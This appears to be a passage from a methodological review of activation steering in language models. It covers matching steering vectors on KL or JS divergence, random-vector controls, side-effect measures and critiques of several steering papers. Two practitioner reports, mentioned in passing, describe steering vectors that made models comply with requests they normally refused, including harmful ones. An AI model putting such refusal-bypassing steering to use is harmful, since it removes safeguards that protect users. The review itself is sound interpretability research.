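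In some methods, setting the coefficient to zero does not turn steering off. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* moves activations on the wrong side of a boundary to a target, which is the average for well-behaved responses plus α standard deviations. At α = 0, it still moves them to the average. The control for such a method has to set the change in activations to zero while leaving the rest of the steering code running.

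## Comparing steering directions at equal divergence

The effects of two steering vectors are hard to compare unless both vectors change the model's next-token distribution by the same amount. Otherwise, the vector with the larger effect on the target may just be the one that changes the output more overall. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting each vector's strength until both produce a chosen level of divergence, then comparing their effects on the target.

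### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can change the output by different amounts, because the KL from a small change depends on direction as well as length. The six-token example illustrates this with three directions that act directly on the logits. The target measure is the logit difference between token 6 and token 1. Direction X raises the logit of token 6, direction Y lowers the logit of token 1, and direction Z does both by equal amounts.

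| | Effect at length 1 | Forward KL at length 1 | Length at a KL of 0.1 | Effect at a KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.007 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.109 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Z | 1.41 | 0.062 | 1.28 | 1.81 |

X has the largest effect at equal forward KL, although Z has the largest at equal length. Raising token 6 adds little to forward KL because its baseline probability is only 0.01. With a reverse KL budget of 0.1 instead, the effects of X and Z would be 2.16 and 1.88, so X's lead would shrink from 48% to 15%.

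Setting the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length doesn't ensure equal divergence either. Sadeghi and Becker found that a fraction of 0.1 gave an average KL of about 0.001 to 0.002 nats on neutral text in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In Gemma-3-12B, the same fraction gave a side effect about 100 times larger, so they used 0.01 there.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of neutral prompts that is separate from the prompts used to test the target behaviour. Fix the token positions and the direction of KL.
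2. Choose a KL budget.
3. For each vector, including any random controls, search for the strength that produces this KL on the neutral prompts.
4. Fix the strengths, then compare the target measures on the test prompts.

The search usually takes few steps because, at small strengths, KL grows roughly with the square of the strength. If a strength of 1 gives a KL of 0.04 and the budget is 0.09, the next strength to try is √(0.09/0.04) = 1.5. Once the researcher has one strength with a KL below the budget and another with a KL above it, they can try strengths between them.

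Sadeghi and Becker avoid the search by running each vector at six strengths and estimating its effect at the budget. If the two strengths nearest the budget κ give KLs of K₁ and K₂ and effects of S₁ and S₂, the estimate is

S(κ) = S₁ + (S₂ − S₁)(√κ − √K₁) / (√K₂ − √K₁)

They interpolate in √K because it grows roughly in proportion to the strength, as the effect does for a small push.

The target scores must not influence the choice of strength. If a researcher tried ten strengths for a favoured vector and kept the best result, but ran the controls at only one, the favoured vector would have an advantage from the selection alone.

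A researcher also has to decide how closely the KLs must match. If the accepted range is 0.09 to 0.11 nats and the effect grows with √KL, two vectors at opposite ends of the range can differ in effect by about 11% because of the KL mismatch alone. Smaller differences are not reliable unless the KLs match more closely.

### What determines the effect at a fixed KL

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, give a formula that explains what matching on KL removes from the comparison. Let g be the gradient of the target score, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the activation. Adding αv then changes the score by about α vᵀg. Its KL is about ½α²vᵀGv, where G is the matrix from the earlier approximation, averaged over the neutral text. Setting this KL equal to κ, solving for α and substituting gives

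effect ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀGv)

Doubling the length of v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio doesn't depend on length. It measures how well v lines up with the target gradient g, relative to how much v changes the predictions on neutral text. If G is invertible, the vector with the largest effect at a small divergence budget is proportional to G⁻¹g, not to g. Compared with g, this vector gives more weight to directions that hardly change the predictions on neutral text.

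The formula also implies that quadrupling the KL budget doubles the effect, but this holds only for small pushes. Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the strength, but that the effect per unit of √KL varied with the strength. They therefore say that matching KL fixes an operating point rather than a dose, and warn against extrapolating from one budget to another.

### Comparing one vector with 960 others

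Luo and colleagues used the procedure to test whether a vector's effect is specific to the concept it was built from. They built a contrastive activation addition vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They added it at layer 28 to the tokens after the prompt and measured how much this changed the logit difference between two possible answers on 128 questions. All the vectors they compared had an average forward KL of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, over a fixed horizon of 16 tokens.

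The comparison vectors came from three families, with 320 draws from each:

- Isotropic vectors point in random directions in the whole activation space.
- PCA vectors point in random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized vectors use the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin toss for each pair decides which example to subtract from the other.

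The real vector had a mean effect of 4.23.

| | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The real vector's effect exceeded the 95th percentile of every family, but Luo and colleagues had set a stricter threshold in advance, requiring a p-value below 0.01 after correcting for three comparisons. The unadjusted p-value is the number of draws at or above the real effect, plus 1, divided by 321. With 320 draws, even one such draw from the isotropic family would have made the vector fail that comparison. The vector met the threshold against the isotropic and PCA families but not against the sign-randomized one. Its effect was only 3% above the sign-randomized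 family's 95th percentile, a difference well within what the accepted range of KLs could produce.

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to pass a test on the questions with the worst results. They compared the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, with the same statistic for the other vectors. The vector's value was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven questions by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The vector failed this test against all three families, and the overall verdict was negative because it required passing every test. However, they had not established how often a truly specific vector would pass the worst-case test, so this failure is weak evidence that the vector is not specific.

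In a test of the same kind, with 512 questions and 999 draws per family, vectors that made the model continue an English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Vectors for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. The sign-randomized family assumes that either sign is equally likely for each pair, and relaxing this assumption slightly turned all three passes into failures.

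### Controls that resemble the original vector

The sign-randomized family is hard to beat partly because many of its members closely resemble the real vector. The four members with larger effects than the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. If the differences within pairs lie largely along the same direction, adding them with random signs still gives a vector along that direction or its opposite.

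Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosines is approximately

A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels, so adding more pairs doesn't by itself make the controls less similar to the real vector. For this vector A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Neither number requires running the model again, because both come from the saved activations.

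The test is still valid despite this similarity, but failing to beat these controls shows only that the real vector did not clearly outperform a family that includes close copies of it. A random vector might still do worse.

The comparison also shows how much of the effect other vectors can produce. The averages below pool all three families.

| Cosine with the real vector | Mean effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
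|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of just 0.30 to the real vector had almost three-quarters of its effect. Beating isotropic vectors is therefore a weak test, since their cosines with the real vector are all close to 0. Passing it shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that this particular direction is the right one. Luo and colleagues examined the cosines only after seeing the results, and the three families also differ in other ways, so the table describes this one case and does not isolate the influence of alignment.

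The formula for a fixed KL was only approximate at a budget of 0.1. It predicts opposite effects for v and −v, so isotropic vectors should average about zero, but they averaged 1.12. The effect also leveled off in a separate test, where Luo and colleagues built vectors with a known cosine to the target gradient. Raising that cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, multiplied the effect by only 2.5.

Matching on KL can't correct for a poor target measure. Luo and colleagues later tested the same approach on 64 facts, presenting each once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In both models and on both measures, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four cases it also lowered that score when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. This suggests that the vector made the models more likely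 to disagree with the user in general.

### Different budgets for different questions

Studies that match vectors on KL differ widely in the budget, text and baseline they use. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) compares eight ways of learning sparse features to find which gives the most effective steering for the same change in the output.

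| | Luo and colleagues | Sadeghi and Becker | Kaneko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (nats) | 0.09–0.11 | 0.0013–0.0028 | 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 per token |
| Text | Neutral prompts, 16-token horizon | Next token after 200 neutral sentences | Development text from the task |
| Baseline | Unsteered model | Unsteered model | Each method's own model at zero strength |
| Purpose | Test whether an effect is specific to a vector | Find which directions are best for detecting and for steering | Compare methods of learning features |

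Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any single token's probability to about 0.22 when the KL divergence is 0.1 nats, and to about 0.03 when it is 0.002 nats.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of steering directions ranging from a probe to the mean difference. The probe is good at detecting whether a text contains a concept, and the mean difference is the difference between the mean activations for texts with and without the concept. At equal KL, a direction near the best probe for truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

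They explain most of this with two quantities, each direction's cosine with the mean difference and its strength relative to the mean difference at the same KL budget. The directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 and could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly. Multiplying the cosine by the relative strength gives a rough prediction of the relative effect. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 and 1.4 times the strength should have 42% of the mean difference's effect. The prediction was close for truthfulness in Qwen but consistently too low in Gemma, where the mean difference has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers. That component lowers every direction's cosine with the mean difference.

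Changing the budget made little difference to where the best steering direction lay. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the analysis at a quarter, half, two and four times the original budget, the best direction stayed away from the probe end in all six combinations. This check used the saved average effects without confidence intervals, but it requires no new runs if a study has already tested several strengths.

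Kaneko and colleagues also found the same ranking of methods at all three budgets. Their own method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task at the main budget of 0.05 nats. They measured KL on text from the task, so the budget limits the intended change as well as the side effects, and even a vector with no side effects would use it up.

The baseline also affects the comparison. Each of their methods replaces the model's activations with an approximation before adding a steering vector, and they measured KL from that approximate model, reporting the approximation error separately. Replacing the activation at a single layer shifted the output by an average of 0.048 nats with their own method, and by 0.083 to 0.097 nats with a standard sparse autoencoder, depending on the model. The steering experiments replaced the activations at every layer, so the total error may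 have been larger. Equal budgets of 0.05 nats were therefore measured from different starting points, some of which were already more than 0.05 nats from the original model.

### Equal KL on neutral text and unequal effects on the task

One of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments illustrates their warning that methods with equal KL on neutral text may disrupt the task by different amounts. They rotated the activation towards a direction instead of adding a vector, and used a gate to reduce the rotation when the activation already pointed that way. The gate opened less often on neutral text than on the task text, so even with the two methods matched for KL on neutral text, the rotation could still act more strongly on the task.

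Matching KL on neutral text fails in the extreme case of a method that steers only when it detects a request for medical advice. On encyclopedia articles about history, it would do nothing, so its KL would be zero at every strength. No strength would match its KL to another vector's nonzero KL, and its low KL on neutral text wouldn't measure its effect on medical answers. For methods like this, the target KL has to be set on prompts that activate the steering but are unrelated to the intended change. More generally, reporting KL on the task prompts alongside the matched KL on neutral text shows whether vectors matched on neutral text also have equal KL on the task prompts.

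Kaneko and colleagues make the related point that matching the total change in the output doesn't guarantee that two interventions are equally specific to the intended meaning. Two vectors can produce the same total change by shifting the probabilities of different words.

### Random controls with the same Jensen-Shannon divergence

JS can replace KL in this procedure. Ferrara (2026) used it in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether eight open-weight models could report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered each model's activations and asked it whether anything had changed. A model might answer "yes" because it detected the particular alteration or because any disturbance makes a "yes" more likely. To separate these explanations, Ferrara included random alterations that disturbed the output equally, as measured by JS.

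Ferrara argues that matching the random vector on length would make this control too weak. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the directions that carry the model's features, so it tends to disrupt the model less than a meaningful vector of the same length. The meaningful vector would then look more distinctive than it is. In GPT-2-XL, however, Turner and colleagues found that random vectors changed the next-token distribution more than an anger vector of the same length did. Matching on length can therefore bias a comparison in either direction, which is a reason to measure the divergence rather than assume that random vectors are weaker.

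The matching was only partly successful. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the random vector's mean JS was 0.231, close to the target of 0.234. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was 0.080, 40% above the target of 0.057. At small strengths, JS grows with the square of the strength, so lowering the strength by about 16% should have brought JS near the target. In the other six models, the random vectors had a fixed length and were not matched on JS.

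These shortcomings matter little for Ferrara's main result, because the models did not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. Across 11,216 pairs of runs in the two models with calibrated strengths, their answers would have picked out the altered run 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the models had succeeded, the quality of the random controls would have been crucial, and only the Qwen result had a properly matched control.

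Two vectors can also have the same mean JS but different values on individual prompts. For example, one could have a JS of 0.23 on every prompt, and another could have 0.46 on half of them and zero on the rest.

### Setting a strength in advance

A KL limit can also set the steering strength without a search. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) derive a formula for the largest strength that keeps forward KL below a limit ε, which they set to 0.001 nats. Their steering vector shortens a model's written reasoning. They computed it from 50 questions, each with a verbose and a concise solution.

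The derivation has two steps. The first limits how far the logits can move. Let v have length 1, and let a be the length of the logit change per unit of strength for a very small push. If the model were linear from the steered layer onward, a strength of α would change the logits by αa. To allow for curvature, Azizi and colleagues assume that the matrix J, which converts small activation changes into logit changes, itself changes by at most L per unit of distance along v. The length of the logit change is then at most

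αa + ½Lα²

The second step uses the fact that forward KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change. Together these give

KL(p||q) ≤ ¼α²a² + ¼Laα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

Azizi and colleagues drop the last term, solve the resulting cubic equation for α, and then reduce the answer by a safety factor to make up for the missing term. The right-hand side is in fact a perfect square, ¼(αa + ½Lα²)², so the largest strength that it allows has a simpler exact form:

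α = (√(a² + 4L√ε) − a) / L

When L is close to zero, this becomes 2√ε / a.

The guarantee depends on a and L, which vary between activations. Azizi and colleagues estimate them from 50 activations, using the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. Half of those activations have a value of a above the median, and new text may have a larger L than any in the sample. The KL can therefore exceed the limit at some positions, although the bound itself is correct.

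In practice the bound is more likely to be too conservative, because it depends on the length of the logit change and not on the probabilities of the tokens involved. Keeping the bound below 0.001 would require a logit change no longer than 0.063. The changes in Duan's experiments were about 500 times longer, yet the average KL was about 0.001.

For the same reason, the formula does not give different vectors equal KL. Directions X, Y and Z all produce logit changes of the same length, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives each a strength of 0.63. Their actual KLs at that strength would differ widely. The formula provides a safe upper limit, but a fair comparison still requires measuring KL.

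Azizi and colleagues report that, for one model on one set of mathematics problems, accuracy began to fall close to the computed strength. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the limit of 0.001 would suit other models or tasks. The limit also applies per token, so over a solution of 4,000 tokens, a KL of 0.001 per token adds up to 4 nats, enough for the model to write a very different solution.

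### Dual and Euclidean steering

Another approach is to fix the effect and look for the change with the lowest KL, instead of fixing the KL and comparing the effects as above. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* does this with dual steering, an alternative to Euclidean steering, which moves the activation in a straight line.

Suppose the target score is βᵀh, where h is the final activation and β is a fixed direction, such as that of a probe. Euclidean steering adds a multiple of β to h. To find the activation h′ that reaches the same score with the lowest forward KL, recall that this KL is the gap between a convex function, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and its tangent at h. The slope of that function at h is the average output embedding under the model's own next-token probabilities, written ū(h). Minimizing the gap while holding the score fixed gives

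ū(h′) = ū(h) + tβ

where t sets the strength. Dual steering thus moves the average output embedding in a straight line instead of the activation.

The six-token example shows the difference if we use the logits as the activation, which makes the average embedding the list of probabilities. The target is the logit difference between token 6 and token 1. Euclidean steering moves along direction Z, while dual steering moves probability directly from token 1 to token 6. The table compares them when both raise the logit difference by 1.81.

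| Token | Baseline | Euclidean | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.208 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.451 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.100 | 0.030 |

Euclidean steering lowers token 1 so much that the four unrelated tokens gain probability, and token 2, which is unrelated to the target, becomes the most likely token. Dual steering has less than a third of the KL divergence, leaves the unrelated tokens' probabilities unchanged and keeps token 1 the most likely. Direction X comes close to dual steering, with a KL divergence of 0.032 at the same effect.

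A real model can't move two tokens without moving others, because its activation has a few thousand dimensions and its vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. The equation applies only to the final activation. At earlier layers, the closest equivalent is the small-push version, G⁻¹g. The method minimizes the KL on the text being steered, so the KL on neutral text may still be high.

### Side effects per unit of effect

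A simpler way to compare vectors at different strengths is to divide the side effect by the target effect. A vector with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and a target effect of 0.5 scores 0.04 nats per unit of effect, and lower scores are better. This ratio has two problems.

One problem with dividing KL by the effect is that the score still depends on the steering strength α, which the division is meant to correct for. When α is small, KL is proportional to α² and the effect to α, so their ratio is proportional to α. Halving the strength of any vector would halve its score, making it look twice as good, since lower scores are better. Dividing √KL by the effect avoids this because both are proportional to α.

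The other problem is that the ratio becomes unstable when the effect is close to zero. Suppose a vector has a KL of 0.01 and a measured effect of 0.02, with a standard error of 0.02. The ratio is 0.5, but it would be 0.25 if the measured effect were one standard error higher, and infinite if the effect were one standard error lower. If the effect were slightly lower still, the ratio would be negative, which makes no sense as an amount of divergence per unit of effect. If the error in the effect is normally distributed, the ratio has no finite mean, so averaging more ratios doesn't converge.

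When KL is divided by effect for each prompt, one prompt with a weak effect can dominate the average. Suppose five prompts each have a KL of 0.1, and their effects are 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.01. The first four ratios are between 0.09 and 0.13, but the fifth is 10, so the mean ratio is 2.1. Dividing the mean KL by the mean effect gives 0.13, which describes the typical prompt much better. This method still fails if the mean effect is close to zero.

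Ratios between two effects have the same weakness. Sadeghi and Becker divided the effect of the best intermediate direction by that of the mean difference. For truthfulness in Gemma, this ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.87 when they removed an instruction from their prompts. It rose even though the intermediate direction's effect fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.39, because the mean difference's effect fell further, from 0.56 to 0.19.

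Comparing effects at a fixed KL avoids dividing by the effect, so a vector that does nothing useful scores about zero, with an ordinary confidence interval. A study that reports a ratio should also give its numerator and denominator, and should omit the ratio for vectors whose effect is not clearly different from zero.

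## Reading the measures together

Matching two vectors on KL makes the sizes of their effects comparable, but it takes several measures together to show what kind of change each one made. The next table collects the results for the three edits and adds total variation, the share of probability that moves between tokens.

| | Edit A (sharpen) | Edit B (swap the top two) | Edit C (promote token 6) |
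|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference, token 2 over token 1 | −0.13 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Change in logit difference, token 6 over token 1 | −3.69 | +0.13 | +3.27 |
| Entropy change (nats) | −0.354 | 0 | +0.201 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.159 | 0.0067 | 0.193 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.097 | 0.0067 | 0.461 |
| JS (nats) | 0.028 | 0.0017 | 0.062 |
| Total variation | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Top-1 flip | no | yes | no |
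| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Centred logit cosine | 1 | 0.998 | 0.525 |

### Recognising each kind of change

Sharpening lowers entropy and keeps the tokens in the same order. The top token does not flip, the overlap is 1 at every k, and the centred logit cosine is 1. Flattening has the same pattern, except that entropy rises. For example, halving every baseline logit raises entropy by 0.284 nats.

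In a near-tie flip, the most likely token changes, but the divergences and the entropy change stay near zero and the cosine stays near one. The baseline probabilities confirm this, since the top two tokens must have been almost equally likely before steering.

Promoting a rare token makes reverse KL much larger than forward KL (2.4 times as large for edit C). Entropy also rises at first, but this is weak evidence of promotion, because flattening raises entropy too and also makes reverse KL (0.112) larger than forward KL (0.086). Flattening keeps the top-3 overlap at 1, whereas edit C lowers it to 0.67. Listing the tokens that gained the most probability is a more direct check and also identifies the promoted token.

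If forward KL is far above reverse KL and the top token has changed, steering has probably suppressed a leading candidate.

These patterns apply to single positions, and averaging across positions can hide them. If half the positions changed like edit A and half like edit C, the mean top-3 overlap would be 0.83, which matches neither edit. A scatter plot of entropy change against KL, with one point per position and the flips marked, shows the two groups separately.

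### Measures that repeat each other

For small changes, forward KL, reverse KL and four times JS are nearly equal, so one of them is enough. The entropy change can be positive, negative or zero at the same KL, so it can't replace any of them.

KL and the flip rate also give overlapping information, but less reliably when the texts differ. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that flips grow roughly with the square root of KL across 802 configurations of compressed models. Among pairs of configurations whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL and the flip rate ranked the two in opposite orders in 0.2% of pairs that shared a model and a set of texts, and in 8.1% of pairs that shared a model but used different texts.

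Two texts with the same mean KL can have different numbers of flips because researchers average KL over positions before taking the square root. Suppose KL is 0.04 at every position in one text, while in another it is 0.16 at a quarter of the positions and zero elsewhere. The mean is 0.04 in both, but the average square root is 0.2 in the first text and 0.1 in the second, so the second should have about half as many flips.

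Total variation needs no square root and tracked flips more closely. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95% of configurations. Total variation is therefore worth adding when a study compares different sets of prompts. It can't replace the flip rate, though, because steering may push every prediction in the same way. For example, a vector that acted like edit A everywhere would move 16% of the probability without causing any flips.

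### Small KL with a new answer, large KL with the same meaning

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.49, and steering swaps them. The KL divergence is 0.0008 nats in both directions, less than the average effect in Duan's experiments. But with greedy decoding, the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

Suppose that, in a sentence about the size of a house, the model gives "large" a probability of 0.90 and "big" 0.05. If steering swaps these, KL is 2.46 nats, about 3,000 times as large as in the first case, and the top token changes, but the sentence still means the same thing. Treating the two words as one outcome reduces KL to zero, which is a useful check when the likely synonyms are known. Longer passages can be worded in too many ways to group by hand, so a person or another model has to compare the texts.

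Two informal reports from practitioners illustrate both problems. In a search for steering vectors in Qwen3-8B, one practitioner used KL as a filter and generated text only for pairs of layers where at least one vector had a KL above 0.5. The filter found vectors that changed the model's behaviour, such as by making it comply with a request it normally refused. But a high KL sometimes came from a small change in formatting, or from one nonsensical token followed by a nearly normal reply. The practitioner generated no text for pairs below the threshold, so we don't know how many useful vectors the filter missed.

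In the other report, jacob g w started from a vector with a known effect on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and generated hundreds of vectors, at right angles to it and to each other, that were meant to have the same effect. The report uses KL to compare the model's predictions under each new vector with those under the original vector, not with the unsteered model's.

For vectors that made the model write code or comply with harmful requests, KL rose at about the point where the new vectors stopped working. For vectors that made it write like an alien or produce science problems, KL did not show where this happened, and the lengths of the vectors were a better indicator. The author suggested that the sample was too small, since KL was measured at the last position of a single prompt. Both reports rely on one person's reading of the outputs, so they show only that such mismatches occur.

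### Why one combined score misleads

Averaging the measures would require a common scale, which they lack. KL is in nats and has no upper limit, JS cannot exceed 0.693 nats, and a flip rate is a fraction between 0 and 1. A higher KL means more change, but a higher overlap or cosine means less. Entropy can rise or fall, and either change can be harmful.

Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on which measures go into the average. The next table shows the average of forward KL and one other measure, after dividing each measure by its highest value among the three edits.

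| Forward KL averaged with | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute entropy change | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Top-1 flip | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 − top-3 overlap | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Each choice ranks a different edit first. When steering is weak, including forward KL, reverse KL and JS in the same average would also count almost the same quantity three times.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* instead plots four quantities separately against steering strength: the movement of the activations towards the target, the total size of that movement, the cross-entropy of the text and the length of the text. With one method, both measures of movement increased with strength. Cross-entropy was lowest near the best strength for compassion, but for honesty it rose at high strengths. A combined score could have hidden that difference.

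### A default set

Four measures are enough for most steering experiments:

- a target measure, to show whether steering had the intended effect
- KL in one stated direction, to show how much the whole distribution changed
- the signed entropy change, to show whether predictions became sharper or flatter
- the top-1 flip rate, to show how often greedy decoding would choose a different token

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes a similar division for compressed models, separating capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, such as KL and the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. Any distance counts against a compressed model, which is supposed to behave like the original, but distance counts against steering only where no change was intended. The last three measures in the default set should therefore be computed on neutral text as well as on the task.

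Forward KL is the more practical default because several steering studies above use it, including those by Duan, Guda and Luo and colleagues. Reverse KL is better if the main worry is that steering introduces tokens the model would almost never write. Computing both takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is informative.

When the target is a known set of tokens, the off-target KL that Wang and colleagues define can separate the intended change from the rest. It is the forward KL between the two distributions after the target tokens are removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For edit C, with tokens 1 and 6 as the target pair, off-target KL is zero because the other four tokens stay in the same proportions to one another. Their combined probability fell from 0.59 to 0.47, which off-target KL doesn't measure, so that total should be reported too.

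The remaining measures are useful in particular cases:

- JS suits strong steering, where the distributions barely overlap and a few extreme positions would dominate the mean KL. It also divides cleanly into a share for each token. But as *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, it discards the direction of change, so it doesn't show whether a given token gained or lost probability.
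- Top-k overlap suits systems that sample from a fixed number of top tokens, and studies of which alternatives the model considers.
- Centred logit cosine helps when entropy has changed and the question is whether steering changed only the model's confidence. In a large vocabulary, a cosine near 1 needs the stricter rescaling test as well.

### ScopeSAE's side-effect measures

*ScopeSAE* is a practical example of reporting several side effects alongside a target measure. It trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, taking each token's activation from the layer where it matters most to the prediction. It then selects features that are more active on helpful responses than on harmful ones, or the reverse. Steering amplifies a feature by adding 10 to its activation, or suppresses it by subtracting 10.

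The target measure is a win rate. For each feature and direction, GPT-4o compared steered and original responses to 50 prompts, and the win rate is the share in which it preferred the steered one. The four side-effect measures are:

- the perplexity ratio, which is the steered model's perplexity divided by the original model's
- the entropy change per token, as an absolute value
- the cosine between the final-layer activations with and without steering
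- top-1 preservation, which is 1 minus the flip rate

The paper also gives results at double the strength.

| Strength | Intervention | Win rate | Perplexity ratio | Entropy change | Activation cosine | Top-1 preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Amplify helpful | 62.5% | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 10 | Suppress helpful | 35.0% | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 10 | Amplify harmful | 35.7% | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
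| 10 | Suppress harmful | 62.9% | 1.37 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 20 | Amplify helpful | 17.5% | 2.71 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 20 | Suppress helpful | 2.5% | 2.17 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 20 | Amplify harmful | 7.1% | 2.25 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 20 | Suppress harmful | 18.6% | 2.08 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

At strength 10, the side effects are almost identical in all four conditions, but the win rates range from 35% to 63%. None of the side-effect measures would show which interventions improved the responses. At strength 20, all four measures are clearly worse, every win rate is below 20%, and many outputs are incoherent.

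The paper treats the intended effect at strength 10 as clearly separate from general damage, but the changes are still large. The most likely token changes at 28% of positions. If these changes were independent, only about 4% of ten-token stretches would stay the same under greedy decoding. The entropy changes are larger than those of edits A and C, but the paper gives only their absolute values.

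To compare methods, the paper divides each measure's value at steering strength 20 by its value at strength 10. It treats a lower ratio as a sign that side effects grow more slowly as strength increases.

| | ScopeSAE | TopK | RouteSAE | ReLU | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio | 1.60 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Entropy change | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 2.08 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
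| Top-1 preservation | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

ScopeSAE has the lowest ratio in every row, but the cosine and top-1 rows don't match their descriptions. The average cosine fell from 0.91 to 0.82, so its ratio should be about 0.90, not the published 2.08. The published figure fits 1 minus the cosine, which roughly doubled. The top-1 figure likewise fits the flip rate.

Perplexity has the opposite problem. A perplexity ratio of 1 means no change, so the side effect is the excess over 1. On average, this excess rose from 0.37 to 1.30, a factor of 3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that side effects grow roughly linearly.

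A growth ratio also doesn't measure the size of the side effects. If one method's flip rate rose from 2% to 6% and another's from 50% to 70%, the ratios would be 3 and 1.4, and the more damaging method would look better. The paper gives the underlying values only for ScopeSAE, so readers can't tell from the table which method disturbed the model least at either strength.

Part of the measured change may come from the autoencoder itself, because steering replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, while the comparison is with the unmodified model. The paper reports a KL of 495 for ScopeSAE's unsteered reconstructions and 109 for TopK's. These may be sums over the 512-token training context, which the PyTorch setting used in a related experiment in the paper would produce. If so, they correspond to about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token.

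A constant error of this kind is present at both strengths, so it pulls the ratio towards 1 and can make a less accurate autoencoder look more stable. It doesn't explain the whole ranking, since the ReLU and Gated autoencoders have even higher KLs but also higher entropy and cosine ratios. A run with reconstruction but no steering would separate the change due to reconstruction from the change due to steering. A plot of each measure at several strengths would also be more informative than the ratio.

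### Predicting judged quality from entropy and KL

Jafari tested whether signals from inside a model can predict how well steering worked. The experiments covered nine concepts, including anger, London, weddings and Christianity, and used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each run started from the neutral prompt "I think" and generated 30 tokens, with steering at layer 12.

The vectors came from either contrastive activation addition or a sparse autoencoder. Steering either added the vector or rotated the activation towards it while keeping the activation's length. With 16 strengths, this makes 1,152 combinations. Jafari reports 2,304 experiments, which would be the total if each combination were counted once for each of the two models that judged the outputs.

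The entropy measure is the normalized branching factor (NBF). At each step, it keeps only the N most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities and takes the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective number of candidates. It then averages over the T steps generated so far:

NBF = (1/T) Σₜ exp(Hₜ)

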